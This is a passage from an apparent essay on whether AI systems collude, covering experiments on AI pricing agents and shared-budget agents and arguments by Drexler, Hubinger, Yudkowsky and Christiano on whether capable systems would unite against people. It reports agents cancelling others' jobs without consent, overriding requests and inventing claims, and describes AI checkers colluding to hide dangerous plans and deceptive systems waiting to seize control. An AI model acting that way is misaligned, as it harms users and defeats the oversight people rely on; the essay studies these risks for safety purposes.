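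When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their work, a single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of agents that could message one another achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act at all. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

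Rivalry did not lead the agents to supervise one another fairly. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with such interference usually scored higher in total, presumably because some of the cancelled jobs mattered less. Those runs may still have been worse for the users whose jobs were cancelled. In another setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. More than half the runs with the two Claude models included a made-up claim about somebody.

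These experiments measure how well honest agents share things out, not how well a team protects against a dishonest one, which is the reason for having several agents in a system of checks. A team gives up some performance in exchange for that protection. Suppose that a corrupted single agent would achieve nothing, and that a team would carry on as usual if one of its members were corrupted. In the computing example, the team would be the better choice only if the single agent had more than a 53% chance of being corrupted. In the queue for software releases, where Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best result and a single agent 92%, the threshold would be about 12%. Both thresholds are too low, because one bad member can do a lot of damage to a team.

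Teams can also do as well as a single agent, or better. In the software queue, teams that had a lead, knew the priorities and decided early which change to drop reached 97%, more than the single agent. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead once every agent knew the priorities. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions.

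A different remedy worked for the group bookings, where an agent often placed the group's order before reading a message that another agent had already sent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a simple program that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, because a lead could also act before reading.

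All of this supports Brin's view that competition needs rules and referees, but someone has to be able to supply them. Colleagues who share a computing budget can agree on priorities or appoint a lead. Strangers whose agents meet on a booking site depend on the site's owner, who may also have a stake in the outcome.

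## Whether differences prevent collusion: experiments with AI sellers

Unlike agents that share a computing budget, sellers are supposed to compete rather than cooperate. A shop keeps its prices down because its rivals would otherwise take its customers, so each seller is a check on the others. If AI sellers collude, buyers pay more, and economists can measure how much more because they can calculate the competitive price. Pricing is therefore a good test of whether differences between AI systems stop them from acting together at someone else's expense.

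Sellers that collude without talking to each other keep their prices high because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. The experiments therefore also show what makes one AI system hold back because of how another might respond, a kind of restraint that people would want in many other settings.

### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use the same simple market. Two sellers each make a product for $1 a unit, and in every round each sets a price without knowing what the other will charge. The products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller gets more of the customers but not all of them. The first seller's share of customers is

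e<sup>(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/0.25</sup> / (e<sup>(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/0.25</sup> + e<sup>(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/0.25</sup> + 1)

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two prices and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing.

The *competitive price* in this market is about $1.47. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price. The *monopoly price*, which a single owner of both products would charge, is about $1.92. With 100 customers, each seller earns 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price.

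Suppose both sellers charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.66. In that round it earns 41.2, which is 7.4 more than if it had stayed at $1.92, and the other earns about 20. If the other then switches to the competitive price for good, the seller that cut earns 11.5 less in every later round than if both had stayed at $1.92. So the cut is a mistake if the seller values each round at more than about 39% of the round before. Two sellers that are at least that patient can collude without an agreement if each expects the other to retaliate.

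The *collusion index* measures how much of the possible gain the sellers capture:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn what a monopolist would. A seller earning 28 in this market has an index of about 0.5.

### Collusion between identical sellers

The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues used this market in 2020 to study Q-learning, a simple kind of program that keeps a running table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. Two identical programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. They also learned to punish a price cut for a while and then return to the high price. But they needed very long training, so it was unclear whether any real firm would use them.

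Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was an AI system. Each copy could see the prices of the last 100 rounds and leave itself notes. Prices soon rose well above the competitive level. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the sellers' average profit was 27.2, an index of about 0.43.

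Fear of a price war was part of the reason. Fish and colleagues reran particular rounds after replacing a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller charged more than it had originally, by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered the price by about as much. The effects are modest, but they show that the notes influenced the prices and were not just explanations written afterwards.

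Sellers also charged less when a small addition to their instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, even though this gave the models no new information. This early work included a mixed market, in which only one of the two sellers had the reminder. That seller charged less and earned more than the other, but both still charged more than the competitive price, so the small difference between them did not end the collusion.

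### Differences in patience, information, method and size

Competing firms in a real market may have different goals, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to find out which differences matter. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. The monopoly price would be about 31% above the competitive price.

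| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two language models that value only the current round | About 0% |
| One patient and one that values only the current round | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices and one that does not | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
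| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |

Unequal patience weakens collusion because a seller that values only the current round has no reason to fear retaliation. One such seller is enough, since the patient one can't keep prices up alone. In the simplest theory, the price should then fall to the competitive level of $1.47, but it stayed 10% above that, probably because the patient seller held its price near $1.65. Against that price, a rival that values only the current round does best by charging about $1.55. A seller that keeps its price high therefore raises the prices of rivals that have no interest in colluding.

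Unequal information works differently, because both sellers in that pairing were patient. The one that could not see its rival's prices could not reliably notice a cut, so it could not punish one. It settled on $1.60. The better-informed seller tried a higher price, got no response, and moved to $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. Keppo and colleagues give a formula for how patient a seller must be to keep colluding if its rival notices a cut only some of the time. With the profits in the example above, the seller must value each round at least 39% as much as the one before if its rival always notices, and about 87% as much if the rival notices only one cut in ten.

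The pairing of a language model with a Q-learning program is the clearest case of difference preventing collusion. Two Q-learning programs can collude with each other, and so can two language models. In the mixed pairs, the language model held its price steady to signal cooperation, but the Q-learning program did not respond to such signals and kept jumping between prices. The language model eventually cut its own price in defence, and none of the 20 runs settled.

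The prices never settled, so Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two final prices for these pairs. This makes collusion look weaker than an average would. A thousand rounds is also very few for Q-learning. The programs had first trained against copies of themselves until their choices had not changed for 100,000 rounds. A program that trained that long against a language model might learn to collude with it.

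Model size made almost no difference to the price. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion reached nearly the same price as two large ones, though they took 458 rounds on average instead of 195. In the run the paper describes in detail, unequal ability gave the two sellers roles that helped them collude. The larger model kept its price near $1.82 from early on and often mentioned avoiding a price war, while the smaller one experimented more and gradually came to follow it. Once the smaller model had settled into a narrow range of prices, the larger one cut its price to $1.75, just below the smaller one's $1.80, and took more of the customers.

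However, both models were distilled from the same DeepSeek model, so they differed more in skill than in how they reasoned. The result is evidence that collusion can survive a moderate gap in ability, but it doesn't show that collusion would survive a much larger one.

In a smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, differences between the sellers again weakened collusion, but prices were higher than in the earlier runs. Two patient copies charged 57% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 36% when the sellers differed in patience and to 42% when they differed in information. All three prices were higher than a monopolist would charge.

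### Models from four developers

A firm or a regulator would probably think first of using models from different developers, a remedy that none of those pairings tests. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested it in a market with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with their reasoning set as low as possible. Lee did 20 runs of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations: the four in which all sellers used the same model, the six in which two models had two sellers each, and the one in which every seller used a different model.

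More sellers strengthen competition, so the competitive price falls to $1.33. The monopoly price rises to $2.05. The table shows the average collusion index for the last 50 rounds and, for mixed markets, also the average index of the uniform markets that use the same models.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of the uniform markets | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | $2.29 |
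| Claude only | 0.79 | | $1.91 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | $1.51 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | $2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | $2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | $1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | $1.56 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | $2.06 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | $1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | $1.55 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | $1.41 |

Buyers can do badly even when the index is low. The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and customers stopped buying. Buyers in both the GPT-only and Gemini-only markets were worse off than they would have been under a monopoly, by Lee's measure of what buyers gain from the market.

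Collusion depended mainly on which models took part. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some mixed markets were more collusive than uniform markets of the same models, and others were less. The most collusive market mixed Gemini with Claude.

Each model's habits explain much of this. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. The sellers then undercut one another for about 30 rounds. After that, when a rival newly undercut Gemini or Claude, they cut their own price in the next round only about one time in five, so the price stayed where the early cuts had left it. Markets with Gemini usually settled at a higher price because Gemini started higher and was still higher when it stopped cutting. DeepSeek was quicker to cut in the early rounds, so it pulled Claude's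 price down when Gemini wasn't in the market.

GPT kept moving its price towards its rivals' latest prices. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. One model that keeps adjusting its price this way can keep a whole market unstable, but the GPT-only market shows that instability did not reliably help buyers.

The market with all four models is the best evidence that variety helps. Its index was 0.02, its average price was the lowest of the 11, and buyers got about 94% of what they would have gained by moving from monopoly to competition. It was the only market whose index was significantly below that of the uniform markets, and that result is fairly fragile. Lee made seven comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. After correction for this, the difference is just significant on one test (*p* = 0.049) but not on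 the test Lee treats as the main one (*p* = 0.117).

The cause may be the presence of GPT rather than variety. The index averaged 0.07 in the three two-model mixtures that included GPT and 0.66 in the three that did not. The four-model market also had a GPT seller, and Lee ran no market with three different models and no GPT. A firm that added a fourth developer's model to its system might benefit from more variety or see only the effect of that particular model.

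The sellers shared the gains unequally. When two models were paired, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices, yet it earned the least of the three models that colluded. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged $1.85 and DeepSeek $1.79. That six-cent difference shifted more than a quarter of the possible gain from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller, and Gemini seldom retaliated.

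Economists have long known this pattern among human firms, where the firm that raises prices first loses customers to those that follow with slightly lower prices. The pattern makes blame hard to assign, because Gemini raised the price but DeepSeek, which mostly just followed, profited most.

In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, adding sellers made collusion slower and weaker but did not bring prices down to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues reported prices 11% above that level with four sellers and 3% above it with five, and concluded that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows. But they measured both against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Using Lee's figure of $1.33, the four sellers charged about 23% above the competitive price. The same formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, so those sellers charged about 16% above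 it.

### The same model in different roles

If the developer's name predicts so little, the way a firm sets up its model may matter more. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this in a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The competitive price in such a market is close to cost, and most simple learning programs end up charging about that.

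Language models kept prices high even in this market when they set a price every round after reading the full history of their rivals' prices. Two models moved towards the competitive price when they instead read only a summary of their own results and, every 25 rounds, chose the probability of charging each price in the next 25. They treated a high price that failed to sell as a bad price and tried lower ones.

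Mixing the two set-ups did not always restore competition. In some mixed markets, one seller set a high price and the other learned to charge a little less. The first seller sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, but both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator can't judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone. This means that two sellers can run on similar models and still compete if neither can follow what the other is doing.

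### A written ban and an enforced one

A firm or regulator could also forbid collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with an enforced one in a simple market. Two AI firms each chose how much to make of two products, and the more of a product they made in total, the lower its price. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to the other. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how much further the firms divided the market than competing firms would have.

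The firms used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired either with the same model or with one from a different developer. With no rules, the three same-model pairs averaged a grade of about 3.0 and the three mixed pairs about 3.2. The researchers found no sign that using different developers reliably disrupted collusion. This agrees with Lee's results, although the market, models and measure were different.

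The written ban was a fixed text in each firm's instructions that prohibited collusion and dividing the market. It barely helped, lowering the average grade across all six pairs from 3.10 to 3.02 and the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 44%. With enforcement, the average grade fell to 1.82 and the share with severe collusion to 5.6%, and every pair improved, whether mixed or not.

A simple program with no language model handled enforcement. It monitored public data, such as each firm's output and market share, for signs of collusion. If the signs persisted, it first warned a firm and then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round. It could also suspend a firm temporarily, and a firm could regain good standing by changing its behaviour. The program never changed a firm's decisions, but every round each firm received a notice of its status and the penalties it faced.

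Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect by deterrence. The expected punishment must at least equal the gain from colluding, which is nearly the same condition that economists who study crime use. Suppose a firm earns 100 a round when it competes and 120 when it colludes. A 35% fine costs it 42 of the 120, so the fine deters collusion only if the chance of punishment is above about 48%. A 75% fine costs it 90, which lowers the required chance to about 22%. The firms do not have to agree that collusion is wrong, as long as they care about profit.

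The program was far from a complete deterrent. It issued 427 fines in 90 runs, or almost five per run. The researchers also judged success by much the same figures that the program monitored, so a firm could learn to look less specialised without competing much harder. Total profits fell by about 16%, but the fines may account for part of that.

The failure of the written ban conflicts with one result from the pricing experiments. Keppo and colleagues told two patient copies of GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, and their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. In the other study, the same model's average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the written ban, so the difference can't be due to the choice of model. Perhaps the rule was easier to apply to prices, because charging less is an obvious way to avoid collusion. In the other market, a firm that concentrates on one product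 may not recognise that it is dividing the market with its rival. The payments firm faces a similar problem if it tells its accounts system not to collude with the purchasing system. The instruction may prevent an open deal, but the accounts system could still get into the habit of approving whatever avoids conflict with the purchasing system.

### Which differences break up collusion

The studies varied different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether difference prevents collusion. Collusion without communication depends on retaliation, so a difference between sellers breaks up collusion if it removes something retaliation needs. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't detect a price cut. A seller that maximizes only its current-round profit isn't deterred by later punishment. If a Q-learning program ignores a language model's signals, the language model has no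 basis for predicting that the program will return cooperation. A difference in size removed none of these conditions for retaliation, and the two sellers colluded almost as well as before.

Using models from different developers doesn't reliably remove any of these conditions either. Two models from rival companies can both see the prices, care about future profit and understand that a price war would hurt them. They may have different habits, as Gemini and DeepSeek do, but those habits can raise prices as easily as lower them. Of the five respects of likeness, values mattered when sellers differed in how much they cared about the future, and cognition mattered when the difference was as large as that between a language model and a table of past results. The difference between two companies' language models was usually too small to matter. Information, which is not one of the five, mattered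 about as much as anything else.

The limited evidence from real markets is consistent with the failure of collusion between language models and Q-learning programs. Lee cites Assad and colleagues, who found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. But we can learn little from this about whether stations with software from different companies would collude, because two stations that both use pricing software don't necessarily use the same software.

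A firm worried about collusion between its own systems could therefore limit what they see of one another before it pays for a second developer. For example, it could hide from the purchasing system which checker refused an invoice, so that the purchasing system can't return a favour or punish a refusal.

Measures like this can also weaken restraint that people want, because the same conditions support both collusion and that restraint. Two powerful AI systems that hold back from attacking each other out of fear must be able to notice and respond to an attack, and must care about what happens afterwards. If a designer makes them short-sighted or hides each one's actions from the other, they will find it harder both to collude and to deter each other. That matters little where a checker can simply block a wrong, but where protection comes from mutual fear, the differences that prevent collusion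 may also remove the protection.

### From small markets to powerful systems

These experiments show that AI systems can collude without being told to, without talking and without sharing a developer. Buying AI systems from several companies is therefore not enough to prevent collusion. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often collusion would happen, because the results change so much with the model, the instructions and the data the sellers receive.

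The models were also far from the strongest available in late 2026. Lee used the cheapest ones, with almost no reasoning, and Keppo and colleagues mostly used a small open model. Stronger models might be able to coordinate despite differences that kept these models from doing so, or they might be better at exploiting a rival that tries to keep prices high. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in any of the pricing experiments, still colluded, but only with a copy of itself.

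Most of the sellers could communicate only through their prices or output. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the testing company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. The experiments may understate the risk of collusion because real agents can often send messages. A language model that could exchange messages with a rival would not have to infer the rival's goals from a few price changes.

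These markets differ most from a contest among powerful AI systems in that no seller can win permanently. A seller that loses customers in one round can cut its price in the next, so the threat of retaliation never goes away. If one AI system could disable the others in a single attack, they could not punish it later, and the threat of retaliation would fail however patient the systems were. Sellers' reluctance to cut prices is therefore poor evidence that AI systems would hold back from a decisive attack. It is equally poor evidence about whether much more capable systems would join in a single act against people, because such an act would not depend on repeated rounds in the same way.

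Buyers in these markets can also refuse to buy, which is why the GPT sellers earned so little when they charged too much. People might lack that protection. The program that enforced the rules was much simpler than the firms it monitored, but it worked because it controlled their profits and could shut them out of the market. A system able to take that power away would have little reason to pay the fine.

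## Whether highly capable systems would unite despite their differences

The AI sellers could do little more than watch one another's prices, and some kinds of difference were enough to stop them from colluding. Much more capable systems might have better ways to cooperate and more to gain from it. For more than a decade, researchers have argued, mostly in essays, about how much such systems will differ and whether those differences would affect their ability to unite.

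### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't trust. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he describes a way to divide large tasks among AI systems. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find flaws in them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry it out in small steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people.

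Highly capable systems might collude despite their differences. Drexler argues that collusion is easiest when the systems are few and alike, can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier if a plot can succeed without every system joining. A designer can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed goals, giving them few ways to communicate, and having them answer each question without any memory of the last. Any one system acting as a critic can then expose a bad plan.

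If ten critics examine a dangerous plan and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping quiet about it, the chance that all ten keep quiet is about 11%. With twenty critics, it is about 1%.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the critics act independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every sufficiently capable system would discover the same way of cooperating on its own. The ten critics would then all keep quiet about 38% of the time, and adding more critics could not bring that below 30%. To address this, Drexler proposes limiting what each system knows, so that it has less to reason from. He also argues that most of these precautions are good engineering anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers.

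That is a fair point about the question-answering systems Drexler mainly has in mind. It applies less well to agents that work on long projects, remember what happened and message one another, because a firm that uses them has given up several of his conditions.

### Hubinger's case that the systems will be alike

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubts that highly capable systems will differ much. He argued in 2020 that training the first very advanced system would cost far more than running it, so its developer could afford to run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to pay for a copy than to train their own. Competitors, such as a rival government, would probably use the same training method, because it had already worked and a failed training run is expensive. Developers would then use the first system to help build the next, which would tend to preserve its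 character.

If Hubinger is right, people can't count on good AI systems to restrain bad ones, because either nearly all of them will be trustworthy or nearly none will. There may also be no early warning. A deceptive system that expects to be replaced by one with different goals might act too soon and get caught, but a system whose replacement would have the same goals can wait until all the copies can act together. Hubinger does see one benefit in similarity, since similar AI systems would be less likely to fight one another.

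Critics answered that developers adapt one model to many tasks, and that this could change its goals as well as its skills. Hubinger replied that adapting a sufficiently general system mostly specifies which task it should do. Another objection is that copies can still be rivals if each wants resources for itself, just as people often fail to cooperate despite being built much alike. A deceptive system might also get caught through incompetence, however many copies it has.

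Since 2020, several companies have trained leading models of their own, but they use similar methods and much of the same text, and their models make many of the same mistakes. In the pricing experiments, however, Gemini and GPT sellers behaved very differently, so it is too early to assume that two companies' models would make the same choice about whether to betray people.

### Yudkowsky's case that differences won't matter

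Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that capable enough systems could cooperate however different they were. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he claims that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can "probably behave as a single agent". He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He argues that the twenty would naturally cooperate with one another and leave people out, because their agreements would rest on reasoning about one another's code, which people can't do reliably.

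In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI system designs microscopic machines and a second checks the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves the design. Yudkowsky adds a version that needs less theory. In it, the designer hides code in its machines for a new AI that will divide the universe equally, and the checker can see that it will.

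The larger the prize, the less the checker needs to trust the designer. Suppose the whole universe is worth 100 to the checker, half of it is worth 50, and the safe position it would have after reporting the designer is worth 5. The checker then does better by keeping quiet if it sees more than a 10% chance that the designer will share. If it puts the chance at 60%, people would have to offer it a reward worth at least another 25, and they may have nothing that valuable to give. But if the checker is easily satisfied, and the safe position is worth 40 to it, it keeps quiet only if the chance is above 80%.

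Two highly capable systems that want different things would still have a reason to make a deal. They are rivals over how to divide the universe, but both would rather have half of it than have people shut them down. Only nearly opposite goals would remove that reason, for example if one system wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other wanted as few as possible. Building such a pair would take very precise control over what AI systems want, and a developer with that much control could give them good goals instead.

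### Programs that read each other's code

The theory behind Yudkowsky's claim comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AI systems under present law was one example, where attacking counted as defecting. The table shows what one player gets in a simpler version.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
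|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

As in that game, two selfish players who meet only once both defect, and here they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. If the players are two AI checkers, cooperating might mean keeping quiet about each other's wrongdoing and defecting might mean reporting it, in which case people want them to defect.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each player then gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection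 and gets at most 1.

This cooperation is very fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy breaks it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect. If two developers had the same idea but wrote it down differently, their programs would also defect against each other.

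A more flexible program might run the other program to determine what it does. But if the other program does the same, neither ever finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes one option, which is to count a program that never finishes as defecting.

Proofs avoid the endless loop. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code and that never cooperate with a program that defects against them. The basic version cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, it may seem that neither could get started, since each is waiting for a fact about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem solves the problem:

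1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would find that proof, so each would cooperate.
3. It is therefore provable that if "both cooperate" has a proof, then both cooperate.
4. Löb's theorem holds that whenever one can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", one can also prove the statement itself.
5. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each program finds it, and both cooperate.

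Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Critch extended the method to programs with a limited search. The argument doesn't require the two players to want the same things. The programs can differ in wording and in much of how they work, as long as each can prove what the other will do. This is a serious point in Yudkowsky's favour, because it shows that cooperation between very different parties is at least logically possible, even in a single meeting. People would be left out because nobody can prove what a person will do.

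However, the theory does not predict that such programs will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. If the other player has submitted a program that always defects, no program can get a payoff of more than 1 against it. Players can cooperate when they can read each other's code, but something else has to make them choose to.

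### Cooperation that needs only similarity

Two systems may be able to cooperate without reading any code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that learn how similar they are. A simple policy is to cooperate if the measured difference is below some limit. An agent that switched to defecting would become less similar to the other, which would then defect as well. This policy can ignore small, harmless differences that a comparison of texts would not. The researchers showed that machine-learning agents could cooperate this way, but they hope later work will make the cooperation more robust and complete.

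*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops a related theory from the behaviour of language models, which can become more cooperative when they learn that the other player is similar. An agent that considers changing its strategy treats its own change of mind as evidence that a similar agent will change in the same way. Let *b* be the degree of similarity, from 0 to 1, and suppose both players in the game above are cooperating. An agent that switches to defecting expects the other to switch too with probability *b*, so its expected payoff is

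*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*

Staying with cooperation brings 2, so an agent gains by switching to defection only if *b* is less than one half. Above one half, the agents will cooperate even if they start out defecting, because an agent that switches to cooperating expects 2*b*, which is more than the 1 it gets by defecting. At a similarity of 0, the theory gives the ordinary result that both defect, and exact copies must choose whatever is best for both when they act alike. In some of the games the researchers study, a similarity above one half or two thirds makes full cooperation the only stable outcome.

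So two systems can collude in this way without being copies, and a moderate difference between them might not prevent it. But *b* measures how far one agent's choice is evidence about the other's, not how often they name the same tree or approve the same forged invoice. Two models could agree on nearly every exam question even if one's choice about whether to report a crime were weak evidence about the other's.

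### Why trained networks are a poor fit

The theory of programs that prove things about each other rests on many assumptions that aren't true of current AI systems. The proofs concern short programs whose behaviour follows from a few lines of logic. A language model's behaviour depends almost entirely on billions of weights, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a large network will do. Karvonen and colleagues found that even predicting a model's behaviour from its internals is hard.

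Each player must also know that the code it has read is the code that will run. An AI system could show a rival one set of weights and use another, or its developer could retrain it the next day. Even testing for an exact copy is difficult, because two copies of a model have the same weights but usually have different instructions and memories. A copy that compared only weights would cooperate with one instructed to defect.

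The theory also lets each player choose the program that serves it best. In practice, developers choose, and they have no reason to pick a system that colludes against them. The system would have to learn the strategy by accident in training or work it out later.

Similarity-based cooperation requires much less, because the agents need only a rough idea of how alike they are. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that it could arise between agents that know only that similar learning procedures produced them. For trained networks, the theory therefore currently supports Hubinger's worry about similar systems more than Yudkowsky's worry about different ones. This is a reason to want variety among systems, as long as they differ in how they make decisions and not only in which company sells them.

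### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems could well take control from people. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that reading one another's code probably won't do much to help them cooperate early on. He expects the systems to be messy, so they will have to study one another as people study them now, by watching their behaviour and using the same tools. Critics have answered that a much more capable AI might understand networks even though people have failed to. They are right, but systems would have to acquire that ability, and people might be able to test for it as it develops.

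Christiano also argues that checks don't have to depend on what AI systems want. Developers can train a system to raise good objections to other systems' proposals, and keep searching until they find one that does. He had worked out the reasoning in 2015, in *On heterogeneous objectives*, using an example in which two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A stolen cookie is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent stops the theft, it gets 1 and the thief loses 2.

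If two agents both steal and neither interferes, each gets 1. An agent that steals while stopping the other gets 2, and if both do this, each loses 1. Although stopping the other always gets an agent more that day, the agents might promise to let each other steal. If they can't make promises, they can deter interference by retaliating the next day. If they meet only once, they may still cooperate by reading or predicting each other's reasoning. Christiano concedes that blocking these forms of cooperation one at a time is not reassuring, because there may always be another.

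He answers that gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, doesn't reward this sort of bargain. It takes a situation as it arose, works out how the score would have changed if the system had acted slightly differently, and adjusts the system accordingly. Because it holds the situation fixed, the agent gets no credit for having made the other one lenient. An agent that watches a theft and does nothing would have scored 1 more by interfering, so training pushes it to interfere. In simple mathematical settings, the system is guaranteed to do almost as well over many rounds as any fixed alternative would have done in the same situations. This rules out a system that keeps letting thefts pass, because it would do much worse than one that always stopped them.

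Christiano acknowledges that large networks don't meet the conditions for that guarantee. He also excludes systems that pursue long-term goals in an open-ended way, and says we should expect several such systems to act on some combination of their goals. The remaining danger is that training unintentionally produces such a system. It could object honestly to every bad proposal in training, then keep quiet about one when it had enough to gain. Retraining it afterwards would be too late if people had already lost control.

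The payments firm could train its accounts system on thousands of planted invoices. Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect that the system would then refuse ordinary frauds, whatever its goals. It gives much less reason to expect the system to refuse a fraud that would bring in enough money to buy the firm, especially if the system can tell planted invoices from real ones.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Yudkowsky's claim is about systems advanced enough to reason about one another's code, while Christiano's is mostly about earlier systems, which he thinks could greatly speed up research on making later ones safe. If he is right, checks that eventually fail could still be very useful, but people would gain little from them if they failed soon or if people spent the time before then building stronger systems.

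### Whom a balance protects

If Drexler and Christiano are right that no AI system can take over because the others would stop it, the systems are protected from one another. But people are safe only if some party to the balance has a reason to defend them or not to leave them out. Poland's neighbours, for example, kept the balance among themselves by dividing Poland, and Hume thought the strong would owe no justice to creatures that could never make their resentment felt.

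How much people could get by bargaining depends on how much the systems would lose without them. Suppose people and AI systems together produce 100 units a year, and the systems could produce 60 alone. The systems would lose 40 by shutting people out, so people can bargain for up to 40. If the systems improve until they can produce 97 alone, people can bargain for at most 3.

People also use land and energy. If the systems could get 5 a year from those, taking them would leave the systems at least 2 better off, even after they lost people's work. The systems might still hold back if they expected a damaging quarrel over how to divide the gains. Mistrust among AI systems therefore gives people some protection, and anything that helps the systems make reliable agreements weakens that protection.

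People might also matter as allies. Suppose two blocs of AI systems have strengths of 48 and 46, and people have 6. The weaker bloc can win with people's help, so both blocs have a reason to treat people well. But if the blocs grow tenfold and people don't, the strengths are 480, 460 and 6, and people can no longer change the result. Even before that, the two blocs could agree to stop competing for people's support and divide what people own between themselves.

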